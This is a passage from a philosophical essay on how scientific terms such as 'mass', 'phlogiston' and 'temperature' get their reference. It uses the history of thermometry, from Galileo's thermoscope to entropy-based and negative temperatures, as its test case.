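| 30 metres per second | 1.000000000000005 kg |
| 30 kilometres per second, about the Earth's speed around the Sun | 1.000000005 kg |
| One tenth of the speed of light | 1.005 kg |
| Six tenths of the speed of light | 1.25 kg |

Suppose a laboratory has two ways of finding a body's mass. The staff can weigh the body at rest, which gives *m*, or they can let it run into a target, measure the momentum it loses when the target stops it, and divide by its original speed, which gives *M*. For a car of 1,000 kilograms travelling at 30 metres per second, the two results should differ by about five billionths of a gram, which no balance could detect. If the laboratory works only at such speeds, every good measurement of one quantity is an equally good measurement of the other, so more measurements, or more careful ones, would not show which quantity the staff mean by "mass".

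At six tenths of the speed of light, the second method gives 1.25 kilograms for a body that has a mass of 1 kilogram at rest. This reading is 25 per cent too high if "mass" names proper mass, but correct if it names relativistic mass. Physicists can settle which mass the word names only by deciding how to use it, and most now use it for proper mass. In general, a test that people use only in a narrow range may not determine which of the quantities that agree in that range a term refers to.

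But partial reference does not bring operationalism back. A worn scale that shows 1.1 kilograms for a 1-kilogram cannonball gives the wrong value for both quantities, and repairing it brings its readings closer to both. A Newtonian could therefore find and correct errors in his instruments, even though there was no fact about which of the two quantities he was measuring.

Newton's definition of mass as "quantity of matter" arguably favours proper mass, since a cannonball does not gain matter by flying, but he also used quantity of matter to define momentum, which favours relativistic mass. Papineau (1996) holds in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that both quantities satisfy the Newtonian definition and that physicists needed a further criterion to choose between them.

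The historian of science Thomas Kuhn went further than Field. In a passage that *Meaning spaces* quotes, he argued that the laws physicists derive from relativity for slow bodies "are not Newton's Laws", although they have the same form. If "mass" came to refer to something entirely different, Newton and Einstein could not disagree about the mass of a cannonball. They can on Field's account, because the modern word refers to one of the two quantities that Newton's word partially referred to.

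### Phlogiston and caloric

Other critics complain that the causal theory makes it too easy for a word to refer to something. Many eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that combustible things supposedly contained and released as they burned. They thought a candle in a closed jar went out because the air had taken up all the phlogiston it could hold. Later chemists found that burning uses up oxygen from the air, and concluded that phlogiston does not exist. But if "phlogiston" named whatever causes burning, it referred to oxygen all along, and phlogiston does exist. In the same way, "caloric", the name for a fluid that supposedly flowed from hot bodies to cold ones, would refer to the motion of molecules.

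The critics disagree about what the unwanted referent of "phlogiston" would be. Raatikainen reports the usual answer, oxygen, while Papineau thinks it would be gas that has lost its oxygen. This disagreement is an instance of the qua problem, because the phrase "whatever is responsible" does not single out one thing in a process as complicated as burning.

Another of Papineau's examples is "spirit possession", which would refer to a psychological disturbance under the theory. Suppose village priests examine people for possession and usually agree. If any common cause of their verdicts is enough to give the term a reference, their agreement practically guarantees that possession is real. A theory of reference for tests has to allow that a test might give consistent results even though the thing it was supposed to detect does not exist.

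Cummiskey (1992), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, objects to the philosopher Michael Devitt's formula that a theoretical term refers to the aspects of reality that prompted its use. Some aspect of reality always prompts the use of a term, so on this formula no term could fail to refer. Devitt suggested in conversation that the aspect must be "appropriate". Cummiskey replied that this adds very little until someone explains what makes an aspect appropriate.

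Raatikainen thinks the critics are attacking a caricature. In Kripke's theory, the causal chain runs from earlier speakers to later ones, and the first speaker may pick out the referent by a description alone. Kripke allowed that "Jack the Ripper" might mean roughly "the man who committed all these murders, or most of them". On that reading, if each murder had a different culprit, there was no Jack the Ripper. "Phlogiston" could likewise mean "the substance emitted in combustion", and since there is no such substance, the word refers to nothing.

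This is a good defence of Kripke, but it gives the description a larger part in the theory. A word that refers by description alone refers to nothing if nothing fits the description, and scientists' first descriptions are nearly always partly false. Franklin's description of electricity, for instance, was only roughly right. Putnam's answer was to give past speakers the benefit of the doubt. Hao recounts in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that Putnam took Niels Bohr's early use of "electron" to refer to electrons, although Bohr described them wrongly, because Bohr would have accepted a reasonable correction. Putnam thought that no reasonable correction could turn the description of phlogiston into one of oxygen. Hao objects that Putnam gave no rule for telling reasonable corrections from unreasonable ones.

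### One word on different occasions

Philip Kitcher suggested that a word may refer in different ways on different occasions. In his example, the chemist Joseph Priestley focused sunlight on mercuric oxide in 1774 and collected the gas that came off. Priestley found it "five or six times better than common air" for breathing and burning. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he believed that it supported burning so well by containing no phlogiston and being able to absorb a great deal. According to Hao, Kitcher held that the phrase referred to oxygen when Priestley meant the gas he had isolated, and to nothing when he meant whatever fitted the phlogiston theory.

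Kitcher's distinction explains how other chemists could learn about oxygen from Priestley's reports while rejecting his theory. But it requires a judgement about what he meant each time he used the phrase, and Hao accepts that some cases will remain ambiguous. It also helps less with instruments than with gases in jars. When a cook means "the quantity that my scale has just detected", the flour's mass, the force on the plate and the bend in the bar have all affected the reading. The distinction shows that she means something that affected the reading, but not which of these it is.

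### A description of the cause

Causal descriptivism is the view that a causal relation and a description of the kind of thing the cause must be together fix a term's reference. Hao illustrates the need for a description with a story adapted from Berent Enç. A gardener named Smith finds his lettuces destroyed and gives the name "Snowwhite" to whatever destroyed them. The next morning he finds his teacup broken. He has no reason to say whether Snowwhite broke it unless he has inferred something about Snowwhite from tooth marks or footprints. Similarly, someone who builds a second instrument for a quantity needs some idea of what the first one detected before she can try to detect it again.

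In Stathis Psillos's formulation of the view, as Hao gives it, a term refers to *x* if and only if *x* causes certain phenomena and fits a description *D* of how it causes them. Oxygen helps cause combustion, but not by leaving the burning body, so "phlogiston" does not refer to it.

Priestley's mercuric oxide shows how badly the old description fits. About 217 grams of the oxide yield 201 grams of mercury and 16 grams of oxygen. On the phlogiston theory, the oxide becomes a metal by taking in phlogiston, yet the metal weighs 16 grams less than the oxide. Rivat notes that phlogiston theorists commonly explained such changes in weight by supposing that phlogiston was lighter than air, which they had no independent way to test. They thought a substance entered the oxide when in fact one left it, which is a more serious mistake than getting an amount slightly wrong.

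Several philosophers use the name "causal descriptivism" for a different view, which Raatikainen traces to David Lewis and Fred Kroon. In this view, speakers associate a name *N* with the description "the entity standing in relation *R* to my current use of *N*", where *R* is whatever relation the causal theory proposes. Raatikainen points out that this view would share any difficulties the causal theory has with phlogiston and the qua problem. The objection is sound, but it does not apply to Psillos's version, in which the description concerns how the cause acts. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny also accepted a small descriptive element, holding that a person who introduces a name must have in mind a general category such as "animal" or "material object". For a measured term, however, a category as broad as "quantity" would leave every link in the kitchen scale's causal chain as a candidate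 referent.

Psillos's formula leaves open how much *D* should contain. If it contains too much, nothing will fit it. Early experimenters believed that electrons have a definite position and momentum at all times, which quantum mechanics later showed to be false. If *D* contains too little, it will again fail to single out one thing. Psillos thought that "luminiferous ether", the nineteenth-century name for a medium that carries light waves, referred to the electromagnetic field, because the two play much the same part in explaining light. Rivat answers that this leaves out the ether's mechanical nature and molecular structure, and that a description thin enough to fit the field might also fit very different things, such as collections of photons. Cummiskey prefers a deliberately loose, metaphorical description, which succeeds if scientists later find something roughly similar to what it implied.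 This suits electricity, which early researchers compared to a fluid, but it sets no limit on how rough the similarity may be.

### Recent proposals

Hao reports that Carl Hoefer and Genoveva Martí (2020) argued that physicists introduced "neutrino" for a particle that would carry the energy and angular momentum apparently missing from a form of radioactive decay, not for the cause of any observed effect. Hao doubts the example, because physicists had already studied that decay in many experiments, but accepts that some terms begin without any observed effect. On this account, such a term depends on its theoretical description until an experiment connects it to something. This is less of a problem for a term that people introduce by a test, since they have readings from the start.

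Iikawa and Sasaki (2024) proposed judging a term by a later theory. As Hao describes their view, the referent must fit the later theory's core description of it, and that core must explain why some older description, which the later theory keeps, picks out the same thing. This gives sensible results for the history of science, but it is much less useful to people who want to know whether a test they use now has a referent, because they do not have the later theory. Hao also objects that the proposal drops the causal link to observed phenomena.

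Rivat tries to give an answer that scientists can use before the later theory arrives. He limits a term's reference to what one can specify within the range where its theory makes accurate predictions. Around 1911, Ernest Rutherford concluded that atoms have a small, heavy, charged centre, because some of the charged particles fired at thin metal foil bounced back. His experiments could not show what was inside that centre. On Rivat's account, "atomic nucleus" referred to the compact charge, and describing it as a point played no part in fixing the reference. The account is also useful for theories of burning. The phlogiston theorists had good evidence that something was exchanged, but not that the burning body gave it up. A phrase such as "principle of combustion" could therefore have referred if they had left the direction of the exchange open, but "phlogiston" did not refer because it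 specified the direction.

For Newton's "mass", the restriction removes any practical need to choose, since at low speeds the two quantities differ by far less than anyone could measure. It does not determine which of them the word should name at high speeds. Hao raises the different objection that Priestley succeeded in referring to the gas in his jar even though his theory of dephlogisticated air was completely wrong and had no range in which it was accurate.

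Hao therefore proposes a description that gives both the causal properties that the thing shows in an experiment and the conditions of the experiment, including instructions for building the apparatus. Early physicists could not have said where their theory of the electron would fail, but they knew how to build a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave visible trails. Following those instructions still produces a device that detects electrons. Electrons appear to have a definite position and momentum there because the measurements are too coarse to reveal quantum effects. The instructions help to fix the reference of "electron" without defining the word, so a physicist who has never seen a cloud chamber can still talk about electrons.

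The weak point of this proposal is the phrase "appear to". A burning log also appears to give something off, so a defender of phlogiston could make the same argument. Hao answers that nothing has the properties of phlogiston even under the conditions of the old experiments, whereas the electron's departures from a definite path are negligible in a cloud chamber. This distinction is reasonable, but people can draw it only once they have a better theory of what happened in the experiment.

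### Definitions with a vague edge

Papineau thinks nobody needs to say exactly how much a description contains. He sorts the assumptions scientists make about a thing into three groups: those that definitely belong to the term's definition, those that definitely do not, and those for which there is no fact either way. Chemists might define atoms as the smallest parts of matter that chemical means can separate, which differ from element to element and combine in simple whole-number ratios. Whether having a nucleus is also part of the definition may be indeterminate, but this does no harm because the same things fit the definition with or without it.

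The vagueness matters when the definite part fits more than one thing, as with Newton's "mass". It also matters when something fits the definite part but fails one of the doubtful assumptions, because it is then indeterminate whether the term refers at all. For example, physicists once assumed that the shortest path between two points obeys Euclid's geometry. When they learned that it may not, they could say either that space contains no straight lines or that its straight lines are not Euclidean. Papineau doubts that anything made one answer right. He suggests that scientists keep the old word when they want to appear to continue a tradition and drop it when they want to break with that tradition.

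Papineau's main evidence is a comparison of caloric with electricity. People once took both to be fluids that flow between bodies, and both turned out not to be, yet scientists now say that electricity exists and caloric does not. The two cases are less alike than he suggests. Electric charge does move through a wire, and its total amount stays the same. Caloric theorists expected the total amount of caloric to stay the same too, but two bodies grow warm for as long as someone rubs them together, so heat is not a fixed stock that passes between bodies. More of the old description of electricity survived, which gives scientists a reason to treat the two words differently. This does not refute Papineau's general point, because nobody had specified in advance how much of a description must survive.

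### The amended condition

The cook can now say what she means by "heft" without knowing any physics. She means the property of the flour that the scale responds to, that stays the same when she moves the flour, and that adds up when she puts two bags together. Mass fits this description at everyday speeds. The force on the plate does not, because it would be smaller on the Moon, and neither the bend in the bar nor the resistance of the strip does, because they are not properties of the flour. If she also believes that things with more heft always fall faster, she is mistaken, but the word still refers to mass because this belief was not part of her description.

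The earlier account required a measured term to name a quantity on which the readings depend. It must also require that the users have some description of the sort of cause they mean, and that exactly one cause of the readings fits the part of that description they would not give up. If two causes fit equally well over the range in which people use the test, the term refers partially to both. If none fits, the term is empty, however steady the readings are. The description must therefore be loose enough for the users to be wrong about much else, and tight enough that it could have turned out to fit nothing. The cook's description meets both requirements. If the number for two bags together had not been regularly related to the numbers for each bag alone, and no repair or correction had fixed this, she would have had good reason to conclude that heft did not exist.

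## Temperature as the test case

The people who built the first thermometers did not know what heat is, and much of what their successors believed about it over the next two centuries was false. Yet they eventually built thermometers whose readings agree to within small fractions of a degree, and physicists can now define temperature without mentioning an instrument. The history of thermometry is a good test of the causal account because at each step one can ask what people knew, what they had to assume, and whether "temperature" could refer without a correct theory.

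### From the hand to the thermoscope

Touch is the oldest test of how hot something is, but it is unreliable. Lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water and hot to a hand that has been in cold water. Blocks of metal and wood left outdoors on a winter night have the same temperature in the morning, but the metal feels colder because it draws heat from the hand faster.

In 1611 the Italian physician Santorio published an account of a better test, an air-filled glass bulb with a long neck. According to a friend, Galileo had used a similar device some years earlier. He warmed a flask in his hands and stood it upside down in a vessel of water, and the water climbed the neck as the air inside cooled and shrank. Historians call such an instrument a thermoscope if it has no numbered scale. It shows which of two things is hotter, but not by how much. Because the water in the vessel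 was open to the air, the level in the neck also depended on atmospheric pressure. Later makers prevented this by sealing a liquid inside a tube.

People soon found that the instrument's readings did not always match how warm things felt. Galileo's friend Sagredo reported in 1615 that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, although it feels colder. In 1710 an experimenter blew on a thermometer with a bellows that had lain beside it for some hours, and the reading did not change, although moving air feels cool. Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, argues that such puzzles produced the concept of temperature. On his account, the instrument's first makers thought they were registering how warm things feel, and people separated temperature from the other things that affect felt warmth, such as a body's material and texture, only when the readings conflicted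 with what they felt.

Chang describes this episode as an instrument correcting the senses. Norsen objects that the senses had made no mistake, because they register felt warmth, and temperature is just one of its causes. Both descriptions fit the formula for a reading, *r* = *f*(*q*, *z*). If people use the hand to test temperature, the conductivity of metal is a disturbance and the reading is sometimes wrong, but if they use it to report how things feel, the report can't be wrong. Norsen is probably right that people first used the hand to report how things feel, in which case "temperature" acquired its reference some time after the first thermoscope.

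The people who made the change knew that bodies in contact become equally warm and that air expands when heated. They assumed that a single state of a body causes both. They could therefore describe the cause they meant as the state that two bodies come to share when left touching and that the air's expansion depends on. This description excludes the amount of heat in a body, since a cup of water and a bath can have the same temperature although the bath holds far more heat. It also leaves open whether heat is a fluid, a motion or something else.

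### Finding something that is always equally hot

To put numbers on a thermoscope, its makers needed at least two things whose temperature stays the same. *Eighteenth-Century Development of Temperature Scales* reports that by the start of that century they had tried scales with anywhere from 50 to 300 degrees and reference points that included the melting of butter. According to lecture slides on Chang's book from NYU, in 1741 Micheli du Crest used the cellars of the Paris Observatory and boiling water, and in 1771 the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* used freezing water and congealing wax.

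A thermoscope without numbers can help choose among these. If someone puts it into melting ice on twenty different days and the liquid returns to the same mark each time, either the ice always has the same temperature or the ice and the instrument vary in step. Experimenters assumed that the two did not vary in step, and they did not need a theory of melting for this assumption.

Boiling water was harder to use as a fixed point. Water boils at a lower temperature when atmospheric pressure falls, so a committee the Royal Society formed in 1776 recommended a standard pressure of 29.8 inches of mercury. The committee also advised immersing the whole thermometer, in the water or in its steam, because the mercury in the stem might otherwise be cooler than the mercury in the bulb. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, found a worse problem. Water can keep getting hotter after it begins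 to boil, and water with little dissolved gas can pass the ordinary boiling point without bubbling. The temperature of the steam proved steadier than that of the water beneath it.

*Epistemic loops and measurement realism* (Isaac, 2019) argues that once the investigators had decided to represent the boiling point by a number, they could not choose how far apart their readings fell. If water bubbling in two vessels gave different numbers, they had to find an arrangement in which the numbers converged, and nothing guaranteed that one existed. This is Isaac's reply to the possible objection that the investigators simply redefined "boiling point" until their readings converged.

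### Why a thermometer cannot check itself

Even after both fixed points were settled, thermometers filled with different liquids agreed only at 0 and 100. The readings of 50 and 44 in the physicist's warm bath come from a longer series in *Inventing Temperature*.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Equal divisions on the glass mark equal steps of temperature only if the liquid expands evenly as it warms. At most one of these three can do so, and an experimenter who tries to find out which runs into a circle:

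1. She cannot observe temperature directly, so she infers it from the height of a column.
2. The inference needs a law connecting the height with the temperature.
3. To test the law, she needs a series of heights and the temperature at which each occurred.
4. To know those temperatures, she needs a thermometer that she already has reason to trust.

Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek word for law. The problem concerns how much hotter one body is than another. To find out only which is hotter, an experimenter can put the two in contact and see which one cools. A water thermometer can get even this order wrong near freezing, because water shrinks as it warms from 0 to about 4°C, so the column falls while the temperature rises. Mercury and alcohol thermometers put any series of ordinary baths in the same order, but give different spacings between their temperatures.

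### De Luc's mixtures

De Luc tried to break the circle by producing known temperatures without a thermometer. If equal weights of water at the freezing and boiling points are stirred together, the mixture should lie halfway between them. With weights *m*₁ and *m*₂ at temperatures *t*₁ and *t*₂, the mixture should have the temperature

*t* = (*m*₁*t*₁ + *m*₂*t*₂) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂).

De Luc used a scale with 80 degrees between the freezing and boiling points of water, so mixing equal weights of boiling and freezing water should give 40, and mixing three parts of boiling water with one of freezing water should give 60. When the calculated temperature was 40, his mercury thermometer read 38.6, the olive oil one 37.8, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2. He published these results in 1772 and concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

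The calculation assumes that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at every temperature. Defenders of caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, had reasons to doubt this. John Dalton pointed out in 1808 that hot and cold water shrink slightly when mixed. He thought this shrinking reduced their capacity for caloric and so raised the temperature, which would put De Luc's mixture above 40. René-Just Haüy had argued in 1803 that it would be below 40, because colder water absorbs more of the caloric it receives without getting warmer. Deciding between them would have meant measuring the heat that water takes up at each degree, which requires a thermometer, so De Luc's method was still circular, now because of its assumption about water rather than mercury.

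His assumption turned out to be a good one, since later measurements put the variation between the two fixed points at about 1 per cent. But he could not have shown this in 1772, and his critics' objections were reasonable.

### Right answers from a false theory

Many of these people knew that they lacked a theory of heat. Joseph Black, who did more than anyone to separate heat from temperature, told his students in the mid-eighteenth century that he could not fully say what he meant by heat in matter. In 1780, Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace declined to choose between the views that heat is a fluid and that it is a motion, and suggested that both might be true. Norsen observes that the two camps agreed about the temperatures of particular objects and how to determine them. They could not have disagreed about what underlies temperature if each had meant something different by the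 word.

In 1821 Laplace used caloric theory to argue for air thermometers. He supposed that each molecule of a gas holds an amount *c* of free caloric, which repels the caloric in neighbouring molecules, so that a gas of density *ρ* has a pressure proportional to *ρ*²*c*². He took temperature to be the density of the caloric passing through the space between molecules, and argued that it is proportional to *ρc*². He concluded that pressure is proportional to density multiplied by temperature, so at constant pressure the volume of a gas grows in proportion to its temperature.

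Laplace's conclusion is very nearly true of air, although there is no caloric. If his definition had fixed the reference of "temperature", the word would have referred to nothing in his paper, and he could not have been right about air thermometers even by luck. More plausibly, he meant the same quantity as everyone else but had a false theory of it. He used the same instruments as his opponents and, like them, expected bodies in contact to reach the same temperature.

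Unlike "temperature," the word "caloric" fell out of use, but it could have survived. Norsen quotes a chemical dictionary of 1820 that defines caloric as the agent responsible for the phenomena of heat and adds, as a hypothesis, that it is a fluid. If chemists had kept the definition and dropped the hypothesis, they might now say that caloric turned out to be molecular motion. James Clerk Maxwell later remarked that the word had come to suggest the fluid so strongly that nobody could use it neutrally.

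### Regnault's comparisons

The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault set theories of heat aside and used a weaker test of thermometers than De Luc had. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another, a property he called comparability. In 1847 he published results showing that the readings of mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass diverged above 100 degrees.

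| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

The glass expands along with the mercury, and different glasses expand by different amounts. Comparing readings from thermometers made of different glass can therefore make the cooler of two bodies seem hotter. Suppose one oil bath is at 348 degrees by the air thermometer and another is at 351. If the trend in the table continues, a crystal thermometer will read about 358 in the cooler bath, and an ordinary glass one will read about 355 in the hotter bath.

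Air thermometers agreed with each other much more closely. Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities and heated them together. At about 340 degrees they read 339.68 and 339.39, a difference of 0.29 degrees, which was the largest in the series. He also found that an acid gas containing sulphur differed from air by almost 3 degrees at about 320, contrary to Dalton and Joseph Gay-Lussac's belief in 1802 that all gases behave alike. He decided to use only air thermometers for temperatures above 100 degrees.

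Regnault treated the spread in the mercury results as a fault in the instruments, though an operationalist could have concluded that there were two quantities, crystal-mercury temperature and ordinary-mercury temperature. Chang traces Regnault's response to what he calls the principle of single value, the assumption that a real property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. According to Chang, neither logic nor experience can prove this principle. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) accordingly describes comparability as a minimal condition for treating something as a measurable quantity.

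Passing the test does not prove that a thermometer is right, because instruments of one type could agree perfectly and share an error. Several types might also have passed while disagreeing with one another, or none might have passed. In either case, Regnault could not have used the method to choose a type. He also could not vary everything that might matter, so, according to Mapping Ignorance, he had to judge when the agreement was good enough to support further work.

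### Successive correction

Regnault's air thermometer was still partly circular. Some of its air lay in thin tubes outside the heated bulb, and to correct for that air he measured its temperature with mercury thermometers, the type of instrument he had just discredited.

Chang thinks this was legitimate, and his reasons explain why the circularity did little harm. Regnault used mercury thermometers to make a small correction for the air in the tubes. The tubes held very little of the air and were at moderate temperatures, where mercury and air thermometers agree closely. If they held 1 per cent of the air, an error of one degree in their temperature would change the final result by only about a hundredth of a degree. Regnault also judged the finished instruments by whether they agreed with each other, and errors in the mercury readings could have prevented that agreement but were unlikely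 to produce it.

Chang calls the general pattern epistemic iteration. Inquirers start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. People improved their measurements of temperature this way without at any stage comparing a reading with the temperature itself. They accepted thermoscopes because the readings mostly matched what they felt by touch, and then trusted the readings over touch when the two disagreed about wells and cellars. They used thermoscopes to find steady fixed points, and used those points to make numbered thermometers.

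Scientists used the same method to extend temperature measurement to new ranges. In 1837 Claude Pouillet compared an air thermometer with a thermocouple, which produces an electric current when the junctions between its two metals are at different temperatures. According to NYU's slides, he measured the freezing point of mercury as −40.5°C with the thermocouple, and six alcohol thermometers gave figures within half a degree of that. Three largely unrelated effects thus led to nearly the same number. The modern value is about −38.8°C, so all these measurements were off by more than a degree. Their agreement was good evidence that Pouillet was measuring a single quantity, but weaker evidence that his value for it was accurate.

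### Thomson's two scales

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, complained in 1848 that every temperature scale in use still depended on a particular substance and was therefore only "an arbitrary series of numbered points". He found a solution in the theory of heat engines. In 1824 Sadi Carnot had considered an engine that takes heat from a boiler, does work and gives up heat to a condenser. He argued that if such an engine is reversible, meaning that it could run backwards without loss, its efficiency depends only on the temperatures of the boiler and condenser, whether it runs on steam or air.

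Efficiency can therefore define a scale that mentions no substance. Thomson's first proposal made every degree equal in the sense that a given amount of heat, falling through one degree, would do the same work anywhere on the scale. In 1854, with help from James Joule, he proposed a different rule. The ratio of two temperatures was now to be the ratio of the heat that a reversible engine takes in to the heat that it gives up:

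*T*(boiler) / *T*(condenser) = *Q*(in) / *Q*(out).

If the engine takes in 400 joules from the boiler, does 100 joules of work and gives up 300 joules to the condenser, the ratio of the boiler's temperature to the condenser's is 4 to 3. If the condenser is at 300 degrees on this scale, the boiler is at 400.

The two scales differ in more than their units. If *T* is temperature on the second scale and *θ* is temperature on the first, an engine working across a small temperature difference has an efficiency of *dT*/*T*, which is also a constant times *dθ*. So *θ* rises as the logarithm of *T*. The steps from 100 to 200 and from 200 to 400 on the second scale are therefore equal on the first. The first scale also has no lowest number, because the logarithm falls without limit as *T* approaches zero. Thomson preferred the second scale because its numbers nearly matched those of the air thermometer,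 counted from that instrument's own zero. This was a sensible reason, but one of convenience, since both scales rank all bodies in the same order.

Carnot based part of his argument on the caloric theory's claim that heat is conserved, though he doubted whether that claim was sound. Joule's experiments later showed that heat turns into work, so heat is not conserved. Carnot's result about efficiency still held without that premise, and the term "temperature" remained in use.

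Norsen sees nothing profound in Thomson's idea. He thinks it supported a scale that people already used and told them nothing about what temperature is. He is right that it revealed no mechanism. But it connected temperature with a law that holds for all engines, however they are built. If temperature were only a matter of how air behaves in glass bulbs, we would not expect it to appear in such a law.

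### What temperature is

By the 1860s most physicists accepted that heat is the motion of molecules, the discovery that Kripke used as an example. Rudolf Clausius had argued in 1857 that the absolute temperature of a gas is proportional to the average energy with which its molecules move from place to place. In modern notation,

average of ½*mv*² = (3/2)*kT*,

where *m* is a molecule's mass, *v* its speed and *k* a constant named after Ludwig Boltzmann. This explained why thermometers work. Collisions even out the average energy between a body and the mercury touching it, and faster-moving molecules need more room at the same pressure.

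Temperature is not always average molecular kinetic energy, although textbooks often treat the equation as an identity. Light shut inside an oven has a temperature but contains no molecules. In a copper wire at room temperature (about 300 kelvin), the electrons that carry current have roughly a hundred times the average kinetic energy of the atoms, because quantum mechanics prevents them from all settling into slow states. The equation would give these electrons a temperature of more than 30,000 kelvin, even though they are in equilibrium with the atoms around them.

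The general definition uses entropy. A body's entropy *S* is *k* times the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that are compatible with its overall condition. If *E* is its energy, and its volume and number of particles stay fixed, then

1/*T* = ∂*S*/∂*E*.

A body's temperature is low if a little extra energy makes many new arrangements of its particles possible, and high if it makes few possible. Two bodies in contact reach the same temperature because energy passing from the hotter to the colder raises their total entropy. If one joule passes from a body at 400 kelvin to one at 300, the colder body gains 1/300 of a unit of entropy and the hotter loses 1/400, so the total rises by about 0.0008. That rise corresponds to an enormous increase in the number of possible arrangements, which is why energy almost always flows in this direction. The flow stops when the two temperatures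 are equal and no further exchange would raise the total.

Clausius's equation follows as a special case. For a gas of *N* single atoms, the number of arrangements grows as *E* to the power 3*N*/2, so *S* is (3/2)*Nk* times the logarithm of *E*, plus a constant. Differentiating gives 1/*T* = (3/2)*Nk*/*E*, and therefore *E*/*N* = (3/2)*kT*. For light in an oven, the number of arrangements grows differently with energy, but the same definition still gives a temperature.

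### Temperatures below zero

The two definitions differ most for atomic magnets. In a magnetic field, each magnet points either with the field or against it. If there are 100 magnets, and each one pointing against the field adds one unit of energy, then there is one possible arrangement with zero units of energy, 100 with one unit, 4,950 with two, and about 10²⁹ with fifty. Beyond fifty units the number falls, until at 100 units there is only one arrangement, with every magnet pointing against the field.

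If more than half point against the field, extra energy reduces the entropy. The slope ∂*S*/∂*E* is then negative, and so is *T*. In 1951 Edward Purcell and Robert Pound produced this condition in the nuclei of a lithium fluoride crystal by reversing the magnetic field too quickly for the nuclei to follow. The nuclei stay where they are, and their kinetic energy does not determine this temperature. The rest of the crystal remains at an ordinary temperature for some minutes, because the nuclei exchange energy with one another much faster than with their surroundings.

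A body at a negative temperature is hotter than any body at a positive one. When the two are in contact, energy flows from the first to the second because this raises the entropy of both. From coldest to hottest, temperatures run from just above zero up to infinity, and then from minus infinity up to just below zero. This odd order comes from the scale. If Thomson had chosen −1/*T* in 1854, the numbers would rise steadily from the coldest body to the hottest.

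### Whether the referent stayed the same

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend held that the meaning of "temperature" changed when the theory behind it changed. In classical thermodynamics, heat never flows from a colder body to a hotter one, but in the statistical theory it very rarely can. Feyerabend concluded that the two theories use incommensurable concepts. Norsen answers that someone who reports heat flowing from colder to hotter is using "colder" and "hotter" in the old sense. If the words had changed their meaning, the report would not contradict the classical theory. He adds that Feyerabend equated a concept's meaning with its definition, so every new definition had to produce a new concept.

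Norsen also criticizes Putnam, arguing that nobody can point at a temperature the way one points at a glass of water, and that people needed to know a good deal about warming, cooling and expansion before they could single it out. He asks which discovery about temperature would correspond to finding that water is H₂O, since average kinetic energy and the entropy slope seem to be equally good candidates.

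The first complaint is fair, and it supports the requirement that users have some description of the cause they mean. The question about the two discoveries can be answered from what early users believed. They assumed that bodies left in contact come to the same temperature, and they would hardly have given this up, because they relied on it whenever they put a thermometer into a bath. The electrons and atoms in a copper wire are in contact and in equilibrium. They have the same entropy slope but differ a hundredfold in average kinetic energy, so the old description fits the entropy slope. "Temperature" therefore has a more definite referent than Newton's "mass", which referred partially to two quantities because each satisfied one of his assumptions.

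Some later uses of "temperature" involved more of a decision. According to an encyclopaedia of 1892, a true temperature can exist only where there is matter, which would rule out a temperature for radiation in empty space. Norsen holds that physicists who now give radiation a temperature have found another thing with the old property. This seems right, because a thermometer hanging in an evacuated oven does come to the temperature of the walls. The case of the atomic magnets is less clear. A thermometer touching Purcell and Pound's crystal would have registered the temperature of its vibrating atoms, and physicists had to choose to give the magnets a temperature of their own. Some have argued for another way of counting arrangements, on which the temperature of such systems stays positive. The two ways of counting agree for all the bodies that anyone measured before 1900, so we cannot choose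 between them on the basis of earlier usage.

### The quantity and its numbers

Daniel Fahrenheit's scale came partly from a mistake. He adapted it from the scale of the Danish astronomer Ole Rømer. Rømer's upper fixed point was the boiling point of water, but Fahrenheit thought it was the temperature of the human body. His own scale put freezing water at 32 and a healthy person's mouth at 96. The mistake did not make any of his readings false, because people choose the unit and zero of a scale.

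It is harder to say how far such decisions reach. Sherry (2011) credits Black's work of about 1760 with making it possible to distinguish thermometers, which register how much two temperatures differ, from thermoscopes, which register only their order. Norsen dates the change a century later, to the kinetic theory. He argues that there was no fact about whether one temperature was twice another until that theory, and that afterwards there was, because the molecules in one body have on average twice the energy of those in the other.

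Thomson's two scales are evidence against Norsen's view here. If one gas has twice the molecular energy of another, it is "twice as hot" only on a scale whose numbers grow in proportion to that energy. On Thomson's 1848 scale, the same doubling is a fixed difference in degrees. Whatever scale we use, it is a fact about the world which of two bodies is hotter, when they are equally hot, and that there is a limit to how cold a body can be. Which laws hold is also a fact about the world, though some scales make the laws much simpler than others do. On this view, the causal account explains what "temperature" refers to, but not why water freezes at 273 degrees on one scale and 32 on another.

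De Luc's question about which liquid expands most evenly therefore had no answer until people chose a standard, as Mach held. Regnault's question, whether thermometers of the same type agree with each other, could be answered without one, because two thermometers that give different numbers in the same bath cannot both be right on any scale.

### Whether coherence is enough

Chang instead argues from this history that scientific progress "cannot mean closer approach to the truth", since nobody can compare a reading with the temperature itself. On this view, which philosophers call coherentism, a later thermometer is better by thermometry's own standards, such as consistency and precision, and its success consists in fitting with the rest of the system.

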